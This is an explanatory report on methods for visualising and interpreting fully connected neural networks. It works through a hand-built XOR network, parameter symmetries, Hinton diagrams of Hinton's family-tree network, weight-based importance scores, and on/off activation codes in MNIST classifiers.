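# Visualisation methods for interpreting fully connected neural networks

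## What a fully connected network computes and what can be drawn of it

A fully connected feedforward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), consists of layers of small arithmetic units, each of which takes input from every unit in the previous layer. "Feedforward" means that numbers travel only from input to output, without loops. Anyone with a copy of the network can print every number in it, but usually can't understand the network by reading the printout. Visualisation methods turn some of these numbers, or some of the calculations that use them, into a picture that a person can read.

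These networks are still widely used in 2026, often as parts of larger systems. On their own, they handle tabular data, where each input is a row of measurements such as a patient's age and blood pressure. They also serve as compact models of images and shapes. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) describes MLPs that take a point's coordinates and return the brightness of an image there, or the distance from that point to the surface of a solid object. *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2025) lists other architectures that contain MLPs, including the transformer, the design behind current language models. Each transformer block has an attention step, which moves information between word positions, followed by an MLP, which processes each position separately.

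### Units, layers and training

A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one further number, its bias. The total is the unit's pre-activation. A nonlinear function then turns the pre-activation into the activation, the number that the unit passes on. A larger incoming number raises the total if its weight is positive and lowers the total if its weight is negative. The bias shifts the total by the same amount for every input.

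This report refers repeatedly to two nonlinear functions, ReLU and the sigmoid. ReLU is max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The sigmoid is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* notes that the sigmoid is nearly a straight line around zero and pushes outlying values towards 0 or 1, so a sigmoid unit with a large pre-activation behaves much like a switch. Without a nonlinear function between layers, depth would add nothing, because two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to one.

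One formula covers a whole layer:

a(l) = f(W a(l−1) + b)

Here a(l) is the list of activations in layer l, and a(0) is the input. The matrix W has one row for each unit in the layer and one column for each incoming number, b holds the biases, and f applies the nonlinear function to each entry separately. Each layer has its own W and b. A first layer of 100 units that takes a 784-pixel image as input already has 78,400 weights.

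The designer chooses the number of layers and units, and training finds the weights and biases. Training starts from random values and runs the network on examples with known answers. A cost function measures the error, and backpropagation calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter it. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. No one assigns a function to any particular unit, so what each unit does has to be found out after training.

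### The XOR network

XOR ("exclusive or") is the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The following network computes it with two hidden units, that is, units between input and output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2h2

The four weights into the hidden layer are all 1, the hidden units' biases are 0 and −1, and the output unit is linear, with weights 1 and −2 and no bias.

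| Input (x1, x2) | Pre-activations | Activations (h1, h2) | Output y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0, −1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | (2, 1) | 0 |

The hidden layer is necessary. Suppose a single weighted sum w1x1 + w2x2 + b were positive for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and not positive for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Adding the first two conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, and adding the other two gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0, a contradiction. Ma (2025) explains this geometrically in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, a recap of a standard textbook's chapter on the problem. The two inputs with answer 1 sit at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

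The hidden layer solves this problem by mapping both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0). A straight line can then separate that point from the other two, which are now at (0, 0) and (2, 1). The mapping also loses information: when only one input is on, nothing after the hidden layer depends on which one it was.

The weights here were chosen by hand, and a network trained on the same four examples would probably end up with different ones. Every picture of this network is exact, and a reader can check it by hand. If a method gives a wrong impression of this network, there is reason to distrust it on a larger one, though getting this one right is weak evidence that the method works on larger networks.

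### Why these layers are hard to picture

Much of the best-known work on visualising networks concerns convolutional networks, in which a unit slides a small grid of weights across an image. The grid can itself be drawn as a small image. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (Shahroudnejad, 2021) shows the 96 first-layer grids of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Each is a colour patch of 11 by 11 pixels, and most are recognisable as edges at various angles or pairs of opposing colours. Drawing the second-layer weights the same way produces patterns that nobody can interpret, because those weights apply to the outputs of earlier units, not to pixels.

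A fully connected network on images shares the advantage in its first layer, where each unit has one weight per pixel and each weight can be drawn at its pixel's position. Weights in later layers have no such arrangement, because the numbering of hidden units doesn't affect the calculation. Even in the first layer, the viewer supplies the arrangement, because shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way, and the columns of W to match, leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

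Garcia, Telea and colleagues (2018), in *A task-and-technique centered survey on visual analytics for deep learning model engineering*, take nearly the opposite view. They find convolutional activations harder to draw because each convolutional unit outputs a whole map, while a fully connected unit outputs a single number. The activations of a fully connected layer are indeed simpler to organise, since they fit into a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit, but the columns have no inherent order.

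That lack has an exact form. Take a network with one hidden layer and no biases, y = W2 f(W1 x), and let P be a matrix that reorders the hidden units. Replace W1 by P W1 and W2 by W2 Pᵀ, where Pᵀ is the matrix that undoes the reordering. As *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains, the function stays the same because f acts on every entry separately, so that reordering before f and reordering after it come to the same thing:

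W2 Pᵀ f(P W1 x) = W2 Pᵀ P f(W1 x) = W2 f(W1 x)

The argument also holds with biases, as long as each bias moves with its unit. A layer of n units therefore has n! equivalent orderings, which is two for the XOR network and about 3 × 10^64 for a layer of 50 units. Any stripe or block in a picture of W that depends on which units are adjacent results from an arbitrary ordering or from someone having sorted the units.

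ReLU networks have a second freedom. For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). One can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by α, divide its outgoing weights by α, and leave the function untouched; *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets this out for a single unit. In the XOR network, α = 10 applied to the second hidden unit gives

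h2 = ReLU(10x1 + 10x2 − 10) and y = h1 − 0.2h2

with the same four outputs. Now draw both versions as diagrams in which thicker lines stand for larger weights. In the original, the line from h2 to the output is the thickest of all. In the rescaled version it is the thinnest, and the lines into h2 are ten times as thick as those into h1. A reader who took thickness for importance would reverse the verdict on a network that had not changed. Sigmoid networks escape this particular trouble: *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that reordering works with any nonlinear function, whereas continuous rescaling fails for the sigmoid and for tanh, a similar S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1.

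The problem also affects practical tools such as the debugging program *iNNspector* (2024), which draws units as dots and weights as lines. Because a layer can have several thousand units, it shows only the largest weights and the units whose average activation is extreme. Some such filter is unavoidable, but in a ReLU network the size of a weight depends partly on how the units are scaled, not just on the function the network computes.

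Humayun and colleagues say that practitioners turned from weights to activations because of these symmetries. Using activations only partly solves the problem, because rescaling changes them too. In the rescaled XOR network, the hidden activations for the four inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 10), so the distance between the points for inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) has grown from about 1.4 to about 10. A map of the hidden layer would place input (1, 1) far from the others. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines a symmetry, in the strictest sense, as a change of parameters that leaves the output the same for every input, so neither kind of symmetry can change a picture computed only from inputs and outputs.

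The weights are still worth looking at. Multiplying the weights along a path cancels the effect of rescaling. From x1 through h2 to y, the product is −2 both in the original network, as 1 × (−2), and after rescaling, as 10 × (−0.2). Training often limits the choice of scale as well. A common penalty on the sum of squared weights is smallest at one particular scale for each unit, so networks trained with it tend to have comparable scales.

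### What can be drawn

What a picture can tell depends first of all on which part of the network it draws.

| What is drawn | Question | In the XOR network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Which incoming numbers raise or lower a unit's pre-activation? | Both inputs raise both hidden units; h2 lowers the output |
| Activations on real inputs | Which inputs make a unit respond? | Of the four inputs, only (1, 1) gives h2 a value above zero |
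| A preferred input | What input would make a unit respond most? | For h2, (1, 1) if inputs stay between 0 and 1; without a limit there is none |
| A heatmap over one input | Which parts of this input account for this output? | One score for x1 and one for x2 |
| A map of representations | Which inputs does a layer place close together? | (1, 0) and (0, 1) fall on one point |
| The function itself | What is the output at every possible input? | A ridge of height 1 along the line x1 + x2 = 1 |

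The activation of h2 grows without bound as x1 + x2 grows, so h2 has a preferred input only when the inputs are limited, and that input depends on the limit chosen. The ridge in the last row comes from ReLU, which makes the function a set of flat pieces called linear regions. A map of representations is exact here because the hidden layer has two units, but with 50 units, some method has to reduce 50 dimensions to two. The same method can also map the units themselves. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber and colleagues (2017) set out to explore both the relations between representations and the relations between units.

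Most of the evidence on realistic problems comes from three public image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Fashion-MNIST uses the same format but shows ten kinds of clothing and accessories, which are harder to tell apart. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs of digits on buildings, with variation in lighting and background that MNIST lacks.

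Surveys sort these methods in several ways. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, ask why, for whom, how, when and where people visualise networks, and what they visualise. Their list of what is visualised is close to the table above, but adds training statistics such as accuracy over time. Garcia and colleagues sort by the engineer's task (understanding the architecture, analysing training, understanding features) and by type of network. Shahroudnejad separates the study of learned features from the study of decisions, and puts networks designed to be explainable in their own group. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) sorts by intent, object, presentation and methodology. Object is the most useful of these headings for a fully connected network, because the ambiguities depend on what is drawn. For example, rescaling changes a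 drawing of the weights but not a drawing of the function.

The newest classification does put the model's parts first. *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven things that a program can record: input data, training configuration, model structure, learnable parameters, the passing state during a run, change over time, and output results. The study coded 331 figures from 128 papers published at the main visualisation conferences between 2010 and 2024. Output results appear in 93.8% of the papers and input data in 58.6%. The most frequent purpose is to evaluate performance, in 69.5%. Papers on structure and passing state are rarer, but they are cited more per year than their number would suggest. These statistics need some caution, since language models assigned most of the labels and the corpus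 leaves out the machine-learning conferences, where much of the work on preferred inputs and heatmaps appeared. Still, within the visualisation community, most pictures of a model seem to chart its results rather than show its inside.

### What a unit responds to and what the network uses it for

From a picture of h2's activations on the four inputs, a reader would correctly label the unit "both inputs are on". The picture doesn't show that h2 cancels h1 in the output. To see that, one has to follow the weight of −2 or intervene on the unit. With h2 fixed at zero, the outputs for the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. If any output above 0.5 counts as a yes, the network now computes ordinary "or", so h2 was responsible only for the "no" at (1, 1). The experiment gives the same result in the rescaled network, because rescaling a unit doesn't change an activation of zero.

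A hidden unit can respond to particular inputs without affecting the network's output. For example, a third hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2), with an outgoing weight of zero would respond to (1, 0) and to none of the other three inputs. Its picture would be as clear as any other unit's, but deleting it would not change the output.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that only describe a network, which establish correlations, from methods that intervene on it, which can support causal claims. They still see value in description because it often supplies the targets for an intervention, just as someone has to notice h2 before deciding to switch it off.

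The measurements cited here of how far the two diverge in large trained networks come from language models. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares ways of briefly describing a feature, which is a property of the text that the model detects. Descriptions based on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly typically captured what triggers it better than descriptions based on the output did, but generally captured its effect on the model's generated text less well. Combining both kinds gave a more faithful account than either alone. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores how close a feature stays to its input. It collects the words, or pieces of words, on which the feature responds most strongly, and calculates what share of them also appear among the words the feature would favour if it were read directly as a prediction. A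 plain MLP on images may behave differently, but h2 and h3 show that the gap can arise even in a small, simple network.

Activations and preferred inputs show what a unit responds to. Even that account is incomplete when a unit takes part in several features at once, as may happen when a network stores more features than it has units (superposition). A unit's incoming weights influence what it responds to, and its outgoing weights influence what happens in the next layer. For the last hidden layer, the next layer is the output, so the effect of h2 can be read directly from its outgoing weight of −2. In earlier layers, the outgoing weights lead only to other units, whose responses also depend on their other inputs, so an intervention is needed to find out what the unit is for.

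## Drawing the weights: Hinton's family-tree network

A unit's incoming weights are easiest to read when each input stands for one recognisable thing. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network with inputs of this kind on two family trees and published pictures of its weights. One tree is English and the other Italian. Each has 12 people arranged in the same structure, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relationships link the people: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. The network receives a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and must identify everyone who fits. Colin has two aunts, so two outputs should switch on.

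### The network and its training

Each person has one input unit and one output unit, and each relationship has one input unit. An input is therefore a list of 36 numbers, two of them 1 and the rest 0. This encoding makes Colin no more similar to his sister than to an Italian grandfather.

The 24 person inputs are fully connected to one group of 6 hidden units, and the 12 relationship inputs are fully connected to a separate group of 6. Both groups feed a layer of 12 units, which feeds a layer of 6, which feeds the 24 outputs. These later layers are also fully connected. All the units are sigmoid. Since there are only 6 hidden units for 24 people, the network cannot give each person a separate unit.

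Hinton counted 104 instances of the relationships in the two trees, trained the network on 100 of them and held back four. After 1,500 sweeps through the training examples, every correct output was above 0.8 and every other output below 0.2.

A network without special treatment needed only 573 sweeps to reach negligible error. The longer run included weight decay, which Hinton added to make the weights easier to interpret. After each update, every weight shrank by 0.2%. A weight that does nothing to reduce the error shrinks towards zero. A useful weight settles where the gradient step cancels the shrinkage, so its size is proportional to how steeply the error would fall if the weight grew. Hinton therefore took the final size of a weight as a sign of its usefulness.

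Weight decay can make a feature look weaker in the picture than it is. Decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so two weights of w/2 incur half the penalty of one weight of w. As a result, two units sometimes share a feature and learn nearly the same weights, each half the size a single unit would need.

### Reading a Hinton diagram

Hinton drew each weight as a rectangle, white for positive and black for negative, with an area proportional to the weight's magnitude. These pictures are now called Hinton diagrams. The Python plotting library Matplotlib has an example page, *Hinton diagrams*, with code that draws them using squares. R-universe's *Why Hinton Diagrams?* recommends them over grids of coloured cells because large weights stand out, weights near zero almost vanish, and there is no palette to choose.

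According to the same page, viewers can also compare areas accurately. That seems optimistic, because people tend to underestimate ratios of area, and a weight four times as large gets a square only twice as wide. Unless the user sets a maximum, the Matplotlib code uses the largest weight in the matrix, rounded up to a power of two, so equal squares in two diagrams can stand for different weights.

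In the family-tree diagram, each of the six hidden units for people has a panel with two rows of 12 weights. The top row is for the English people, and each Italian counterpart is directly below. Exactly one person input is on at a time, and these units receive nothing from the relationship inputs, so a unit's pre-activation for Colin is the weight from Colin plus the bias. The panel therefore shows the unit's response to all 24 people, apart from a constant shift and the sigmoid. This makes it more informative than pictures of weights in most networks, where each weight is only one term in a long sum.

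Hinton put names to three of the six units:

| Unit | What its weights separate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | English people from Italian people |
| 2 | The three generations, with an intermediate activation for the middle one |
| 6 | One branch of the family from the other |

Most of the other units ignore nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart have very similar representations. The input contains none of these three properties. They are useful because they support rules that cover many facts at once. For instance, if the person is old and the relationship is "husband", the answer is also old, in either family. Hinton called such a rule a micro-inference.

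None of the six units encodes the person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. The likely reason is that each of the 12 relationship words already fixes the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person asked about adds no information. One of the six units for relationships has weights that separate words with male answers from words with female ones. Hinton expected that a word such as "spouse" would have made the network more likely to encode the person's sex. The features in the diagram thus depend on both the questions used in training and the characteristics of the people.

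Which nationality appears in white has no meaning. For the sigmoid, f(−z) = 1 − f(z), so reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, and adjusting the biases in the next layer, leaves every output unchanged. The neat division into rows has no meaning either, because it comes from how Hinton arranged the people. If they were in a random order, the same weights for unit 1 would look like scattered black and white.

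### Held-out answers and a later reproduction

Hinton trained and tested the network twice, starting from different random weights. It answered all four held-out questions correctly in one run and three in the other, though two runs of four questions each are a small test. An answer counted as correct only if the right output was above 0.5 and all the others were below it. Simple association between people could not have produced these answers, because the person in each test question had never occurred with the correct answer during training. The network also showed a slight tendency to activate the correct person's counterpart in the other family, as expected if the two trees share most of their representation.

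*Family trees / kinship task*, a 2026 reproduction by cybertronai, uses trees of a slightly different shape, which yield 100 distinct questions, 96 of them used for training. Six of its ten runs reached 100% accuracy on the training questions. On the four held-out questions, the ten runs averaged 1.9 correct, under a more lenient rule that counted an answer as correct if the highest output was a valid answer. That is far better than guessing among 24 people, but well below Hinton's two runs. The page describes the average as a faithful match because it gives Hinton's score as 2 out of 4, but the original paper reports 4 out of 4 for one run and 3 out of 4 for the other.

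The features were also less tidy. In the run that the page illustrates, one of three that got 3 out of 4, three units separate the nationalities and three separate the branches, with two units doing both. Generation is divided between two other units with opposite signs. The network encodes all three features, but it has no single "nationality unit". The reproduction used tanh units, a different cost function and no weight decay, after sigmoid hidden units had failed to train, and these differences from the original could have affected the features. The result shows that a network can learn this task without dividing the features neatly among its units, but it doesn't show that Hinton's units were a fluke.

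### Why the first layer is the easy one

In a network that takes images as input, the weights of a first-layer unit, drawn at their pixels' positions, form an image called a filter. Among all images with the same sum of squared pixel values, the one that gives the unit its highest pre-activation is proportional to the filter, so the filter also shows what that image looks like. If pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, the image that gives the highest pre-activation is instead black and white, with 1 wherever the weight is positive and 0 wherever it is negative.

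The same reading works for tabular data, without the image. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* plots the weights of each hidden unit to show how that unit combines the measured variables.

In the second layer, the inputs are hidden units, so readers can interpret a weight only as far as they understand the unit it comes from. The 12 central units of the family-tree network have 144 incoming weights. A large white square in the column for unit 2 means that one end of the generation scale raises the central unit's pre-activation, but a square in the column for unit 3 is hard to interpret because unit 3 has no label. Interpreting each further layer relies on the labels of the one before, so mistakes accumulate. The columns also have no natural order, so *Patch seriation to visualize data and model parameters* treats arranging the units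 as a problem to solve before interpreting the weights.

With ReLU or sigmoid hidden units, a pixel's effect on a second-layer unit depends on the rest of the image, so no single pixel filter describes that unit correctly for every image. Adding up the first-layer filters in proportion to the second-layer weights, as the product W2W1 does, gives only an approximation. It would be exact if the hidden units simply passed on their pre-activations. Bilinear layers, which multiply weighted sums together, can be analysed exactly using the eigenvectors of matrices built from their weights.

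### Biases and outgoing weights

Even first-layer weights are not enough to explain a unit. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, drew a complete trained network that detects mirror symmetry in a row of six binary inputs. It has two hidden units, and the pre-activation of one of them is

z = 14.2(x1 − x6) − 3.6(x2 − x5) + 7.2(x3 − x4) + b

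For a symmetric row, all three brackets are zero. The weights are close to the ratio 4:1:2, so unequal pairs cannot cancel each other out, and any asymmetry moves z away from b. The other hidden unit has almost the same weights with opposite signs, so any asymmetry gives one of the two units a positive sum.

Both hidden units have a negative bias, so they stay off when their weighted inputs sum to zero. The output unit has a positive bias, so it stays on unless a hidden unit suppresses it. Without the biases, a symmetric row would give both hidden units an activation of 0.5, neither on nor off. The diagram shows each bias inside its unit. Rumelhart and colleagues point out that a bias works like a weight from an extra input that is always 1, so a Hinton diagram can include one more column for it.

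The XOR network needs that column. Its hidden units have identical incoming weights:

| Unit | Weight from x1 | Weight from x2 | Bias | Weight to y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

A Hinton diagram of the input weights alone would show two identical pairs of white squares. A bias column would add a black square for h2, showing that h2 needs a larger total input before it responds. The reader still couldn't tell which function the network computes, because the same hidden layer produces XOR with outgoing weights of 1 and −2, OR with 1 and −1, and AND with 0 and 1.

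### Turning the weights into importance scores

Networks for tabular data often have one hidden layer and few inputs, and their users mostly want to know which inputs matter. A neural interpretation diagram draws every connection as a line whose colour shows the sign of the weight and whose thickness shows its magnitude. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) note in *NeuralSens* that most networks have too many lines for such diagrams to be easy to interpret. One remedy is to remove lines that could have arisen by chance. *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks* describes a test that shuffles the target values, trains a network on the shuffled data, and records the product of the weights along each path from input to output. The test then compares these products with those of the network trained on the original data to identify connections that are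 unlikely to be due to chance.

Two older methods condense the weights into one number per input. Let w(i,j) be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and v(j) the weight from that unit to the output. Olden's connection-weight method adds up the products over all hidden units:

c(i) = Σj w(i,j) v(j)

Garson's algorithm, from 1991, ignores signs and works with shares. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021) gives it as

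c(i) = Σj [ |w(i,j) v(j)| / Σk |w(k,j) v(j)| ]

where k runs over all the inputs. In this form v(j) appears above and below the line and cancels, so a hidden unit with almost no effect on the output counts as much as any other. Pizarroso and colleagues describe a different version, which adds up the absolute products first and scales them only at the end. The difference can be large. Suppose one hidden unit takes only x1 and has an outgoing weight of 1, while another takes only x2 and has an outgoing weight of 0.01, with both incoming weights equal to 1. The first version rates the two inputs equally, and the second gives x1 about 99% of the importance.

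On the XOR network, both versions of Garson's algorithm give each input 50%, which is reasonable but doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the output. Olden's method gives each input a score of 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1, although turning on one input raises the output from 0 to 1, and only turning on the other as well lowers it again. The score of −1 is the slope of the output where both hidden units are active, but not where only h1 is active. It is also the product W2W1, the "exact filter" of a network without nonlinear functions. Neither method uses the biases, so the scores would be the same if the bias of h2 were 0 instead of −1, even though the network would then compute −(x1 + x2) on the same four inputs.

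Evidence on larger problems depends on the data. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) tested methods on networks trained with simulated data in which the true importance of each input was known. The similarity between the true and estimated rankings averaged 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, did worst. Olden had helped develop the connection-weights method, but its success is also expected wherever inputs mostly push the output in one direction, because the signed products then add up correctly.

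Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, chose a harder case. Their data had ten inputs, of which only five affected the answer:

Y = 10 sin(πx1x2) + 20(x3 − 0.5)² + 10x4 + 5x5 + noise

A network with eight hidden units fitted to 500 examples had a cross-validated R² of 0.94, but Garson's algorithm ranked the irrelevant x8 above x5, and Olden's method ranked the irrelevant x10 above x2. The formula contains a U-shaped term and a product of two inputs, so increasing an input can raise the output in some regions and lower it in others, much as in XOR.

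Greenwell and colleagues proposed a score that ranked all five relevant inputs above the rest. It averages the network's output over the data for each value of an input, and measures how much that average varies. But it would give both XOR inputs an importance of zero, because the average output over the four XOR cases is 0.5 whether a given input is 0 or 1. In another simulation with linear, nonlinear and collinear data, *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* found that randomising one input at a time ranked the inputs at least as well as connection weights did.

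Despite these results, Garson's algorithm remains in use. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* (2025) uses it to judge which of two electrical signals matters more for measuring each of two chemicals. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* applies Olden's method to a deeper network by multiplying the weights through several layers. It acknowledges that no importance method is a gold standard.

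Pizarroso and colleagues recommend instead calculating the slope of the output with respect to each input, separately for every example in the data. They trained 50 networks at each of three sizes (1, 10 and 20 hidden units) and found that summaries of these slopes hardly varied once the networks had enough units to predict well. They argue that Olden's scores depend heavily on the network's structure and starting weights. For XOR inputs spread evenly over the square between 0 and 1, the slope is +1 at half the points and −1 at the other half, so its average is zero. A plot of the individual slopes would show both groups.

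## Showing how units respond to real inputs: on/off codes and average images

A unit's activation combines the effects of every weight and bias leading up to it, so in deeper layers it can be easier to interpret than individual weights. One can run the network on labelled images, record each unit's activation, and look for what the images that switch a unit on have in common.

### Activation tables and on/off codes

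The basic record is a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit, often drawn as a grid of coloured cells. In ActiVis, a viewer that *Summit* (2019) describes, a row can also stand for a group of inputs, such as all images of one class.

A unit whose column is all zeros is dead, meaning that no input in the data switches it on. It may still respond to other inputs. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3) is zero for all four XOR inputs but positive at (2, 2). A unit whose column is bright only in the rows of one class is selective for that class. A ReLU unit that is on in every row passes on its pre-activation unchanged, so it adds nothing nonlinear on this data.

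A simpler version of the table records only whether each unit is on, writing 1 for an activation above zero and 0 otherwise. Each row then becomes a code. A code for n units corresponds to one corner of an n-dimensional cube, and Duch (2004), in *Visualization of hidden node activity in neural networks*, projected hidden activity onto a drawing of those corners. The XOR network has these codes:

| Input | Activations (h1, h2) | Code | Correct answer |
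| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 00 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 10 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 11 | 0 |

The inputs with code 10 are exactly those whose answer is 1. On/off codes also avoid the scaling problem of ReLU networks, because multiplying a unit's activation by a positive number never changes whether it is above zero.

The disadvantage is that a code doesn't record how strongly a unit responds. If the inputs can take values between 0 and 1, then (0.2, 0.1) also has the code 10, but the output is only 0.3. The input (0.6, 0.6) has the code 11 and an output of 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.5, going by the code would give the wrong answer for both.

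### Average images from a digit network

In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) use on/off codes to show what hidden units respond to. Their network takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, passes them through ReLU layers of 64 and 16 units, and has ten outputs. They trained it for ten epochs (passes through the training images), then recorded which hidden units each training image switched on.

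For each unit, they average all the images that switch it on, pixel by pixel, and separately average all the images that leave it off. They then subtract the second average from the first:

D = A(on) − A(off)

In their pictures of D, red marks regions that are brighter when the unit is on, and blue marks regions that are brighter when it is off. The same calculation takes only a few lines for the XOR network, treating the two inputs as two pixels:

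| Unit | A(on) | A(off) | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | (2/3, 2/3) | (0, 0) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| h2 | (1, 1) | (1/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| Output y | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) |

The two hidden units have identical difference images, although h1 needs only one pixel to be on and h2 needs both. The output's difference image is blank, although the output depends only on these two pixels. This happens because D at each pixel equals the covariance between that pixel and the unit's on/off state, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs that switch the unit on. D measures each pixel separately, so it misses any rule about combinations of pixels.

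Averaging can also merge different patterns that activate a unit. If a unit responds to both zeros and ones, its average image would show a ring with a bar through it, which may not resemble any image in the data. A pixel can also stand out in D even if its weight into the unit is zero, because the pixels of a pen stroke tend to be bright together.

Yerrapati and colleagues connected units to digits by drawing the weights from the 16 units of the second hidden layer to the outputs. Units 6 and 8 have positive weights to the output for 0, while units 4 and 5 have negative ones. Unit 3 has a strong positive weight to the output for 3, and units 1, 4 and 5 have some of the strongest negative weights in the matrix to the output for 6. They conclude that the network does not rely on any single unit and that each digit has its own combination of positively and negatively weighted units.

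That conclusion is plausible, but the weights alone are weak evidence for it. Besides the scaling problem, the sign of a weight is ambiguous. The network chooses the digit with the highest output, so only the differences between a unit's ten outgoing weights affect the choice. Adding the same number to all ten can change their signs without changing any decision. The paper doesn't report the network's accuracy or the number of distinct codes, and it doesn't test the units by switching them off.

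### Codes as a description of a class

Yerrapati and colleagues also use the codes to define classes. They collect all the codes that training images of a digit produce and translate these "allowed" codes into equations that each of them satisfies. For XOR, the hidden part of the code for answer 1 must satisfy 1 − h1 = 0 and h2 = 0, where h1 and h2 now stand for the on/off values, so h1 is on and h2 is off.

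According to one of the paper's theorems, the network assigns an input to a class if and only if the input's code satisfies that class's equations. This holds only if no two classes share a code. In the XOR example, the code includes the two inputs as well as the hidden units, so every input has its own code. For MNIST, the codes start at the first hidden layer and are not guaranteed to differ between digits.

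Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, counted codes in fully connected ReLU networks trained on 55,000 MNIST images. In one network with 20 units per layer, four images of a 5 had the same fifth-layer code as 3,221 images of a 3. With 100 units per layer, no code was shared between digits in any layer. They also trained decision trees, which classify an image through a series of yes/no questions, using only the on/off states of one layer. The results for a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units, averaged over three training runs, were:

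| Hidden layer | Distinct codes | Questions in the tree | Tree's test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85% |
| 7 | 161 | 9 | 97.85% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% |

In the first layer, almost every image has its own on/off code. By the seventh layer, the decision tree needs only nine questions, the minimum for separating ten digits, and is about as accurate as the network. For each question, Mouton and Davel show the average "on" image and the average "off" image, using only the images that reach that question. These averages are less blurred because earlier questions have already separated some of the digits.

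The near-unique codes of the first layer are a problem for lists of allowed codes. Yerrapati and colleagues prove that the list for a class stops changing once it has been built from enough training images. But if every image has its own code, leaving out any image removes a code, so the whole training set is needed. A new image would then probably have a code that is not on any list. Their network's 80 hidden units allow about 10^24 codes, far more than the number of images in MNIST.

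Comparing codes by similarity works better than looking for an exact match. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) gave each image the most common label among the images with the closest codes. For sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, this classified more than 90% of MNIST test images correctly. An untrained network also gave almost every image its own code, so unique codes are not a sign of learning. But similarity between the untrained network's codes was a poor guide to the digit, so similar codes within a class are a sign of learning.

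In *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) plotted the share of each class's images that switch on each unit. In the first two layers of a ten-layer MNIST network, most units respond to some images from several classes. In the deeper layers, each unit is on for nearly all or nearly none of the images in any given class. In the later layers of a six-layer Fashion-MNIST network, a classifier using only these shares was about as accurate as the full network.

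### Differences within a class

Images of the same digit can have different codes. *Interpreting deep neural networks with sample sets* (Venter, 2022) groups images of the same class that have the same code in a given layer. A core unit is on for every group in the class, and a variation unit is on for only some of them.

Venter studied a network with ten layers of 100 units, trained on MNIST. Layer seven had 34 core units for digit 0, 36 for digit 3 and 43 for digit 6. Each group of more than 100 images had only one to five variation units switched on as well. For digit 6, a single code covered 3,158 images.

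A core unit for one class can also be on for inputs from another. In the XOR network, h1 is the only core unit for answer 1, but it is also on for (1, 1), whose answer is 0. Answer 0 has no core unit, because its two inputs have the codes 00 and 11.

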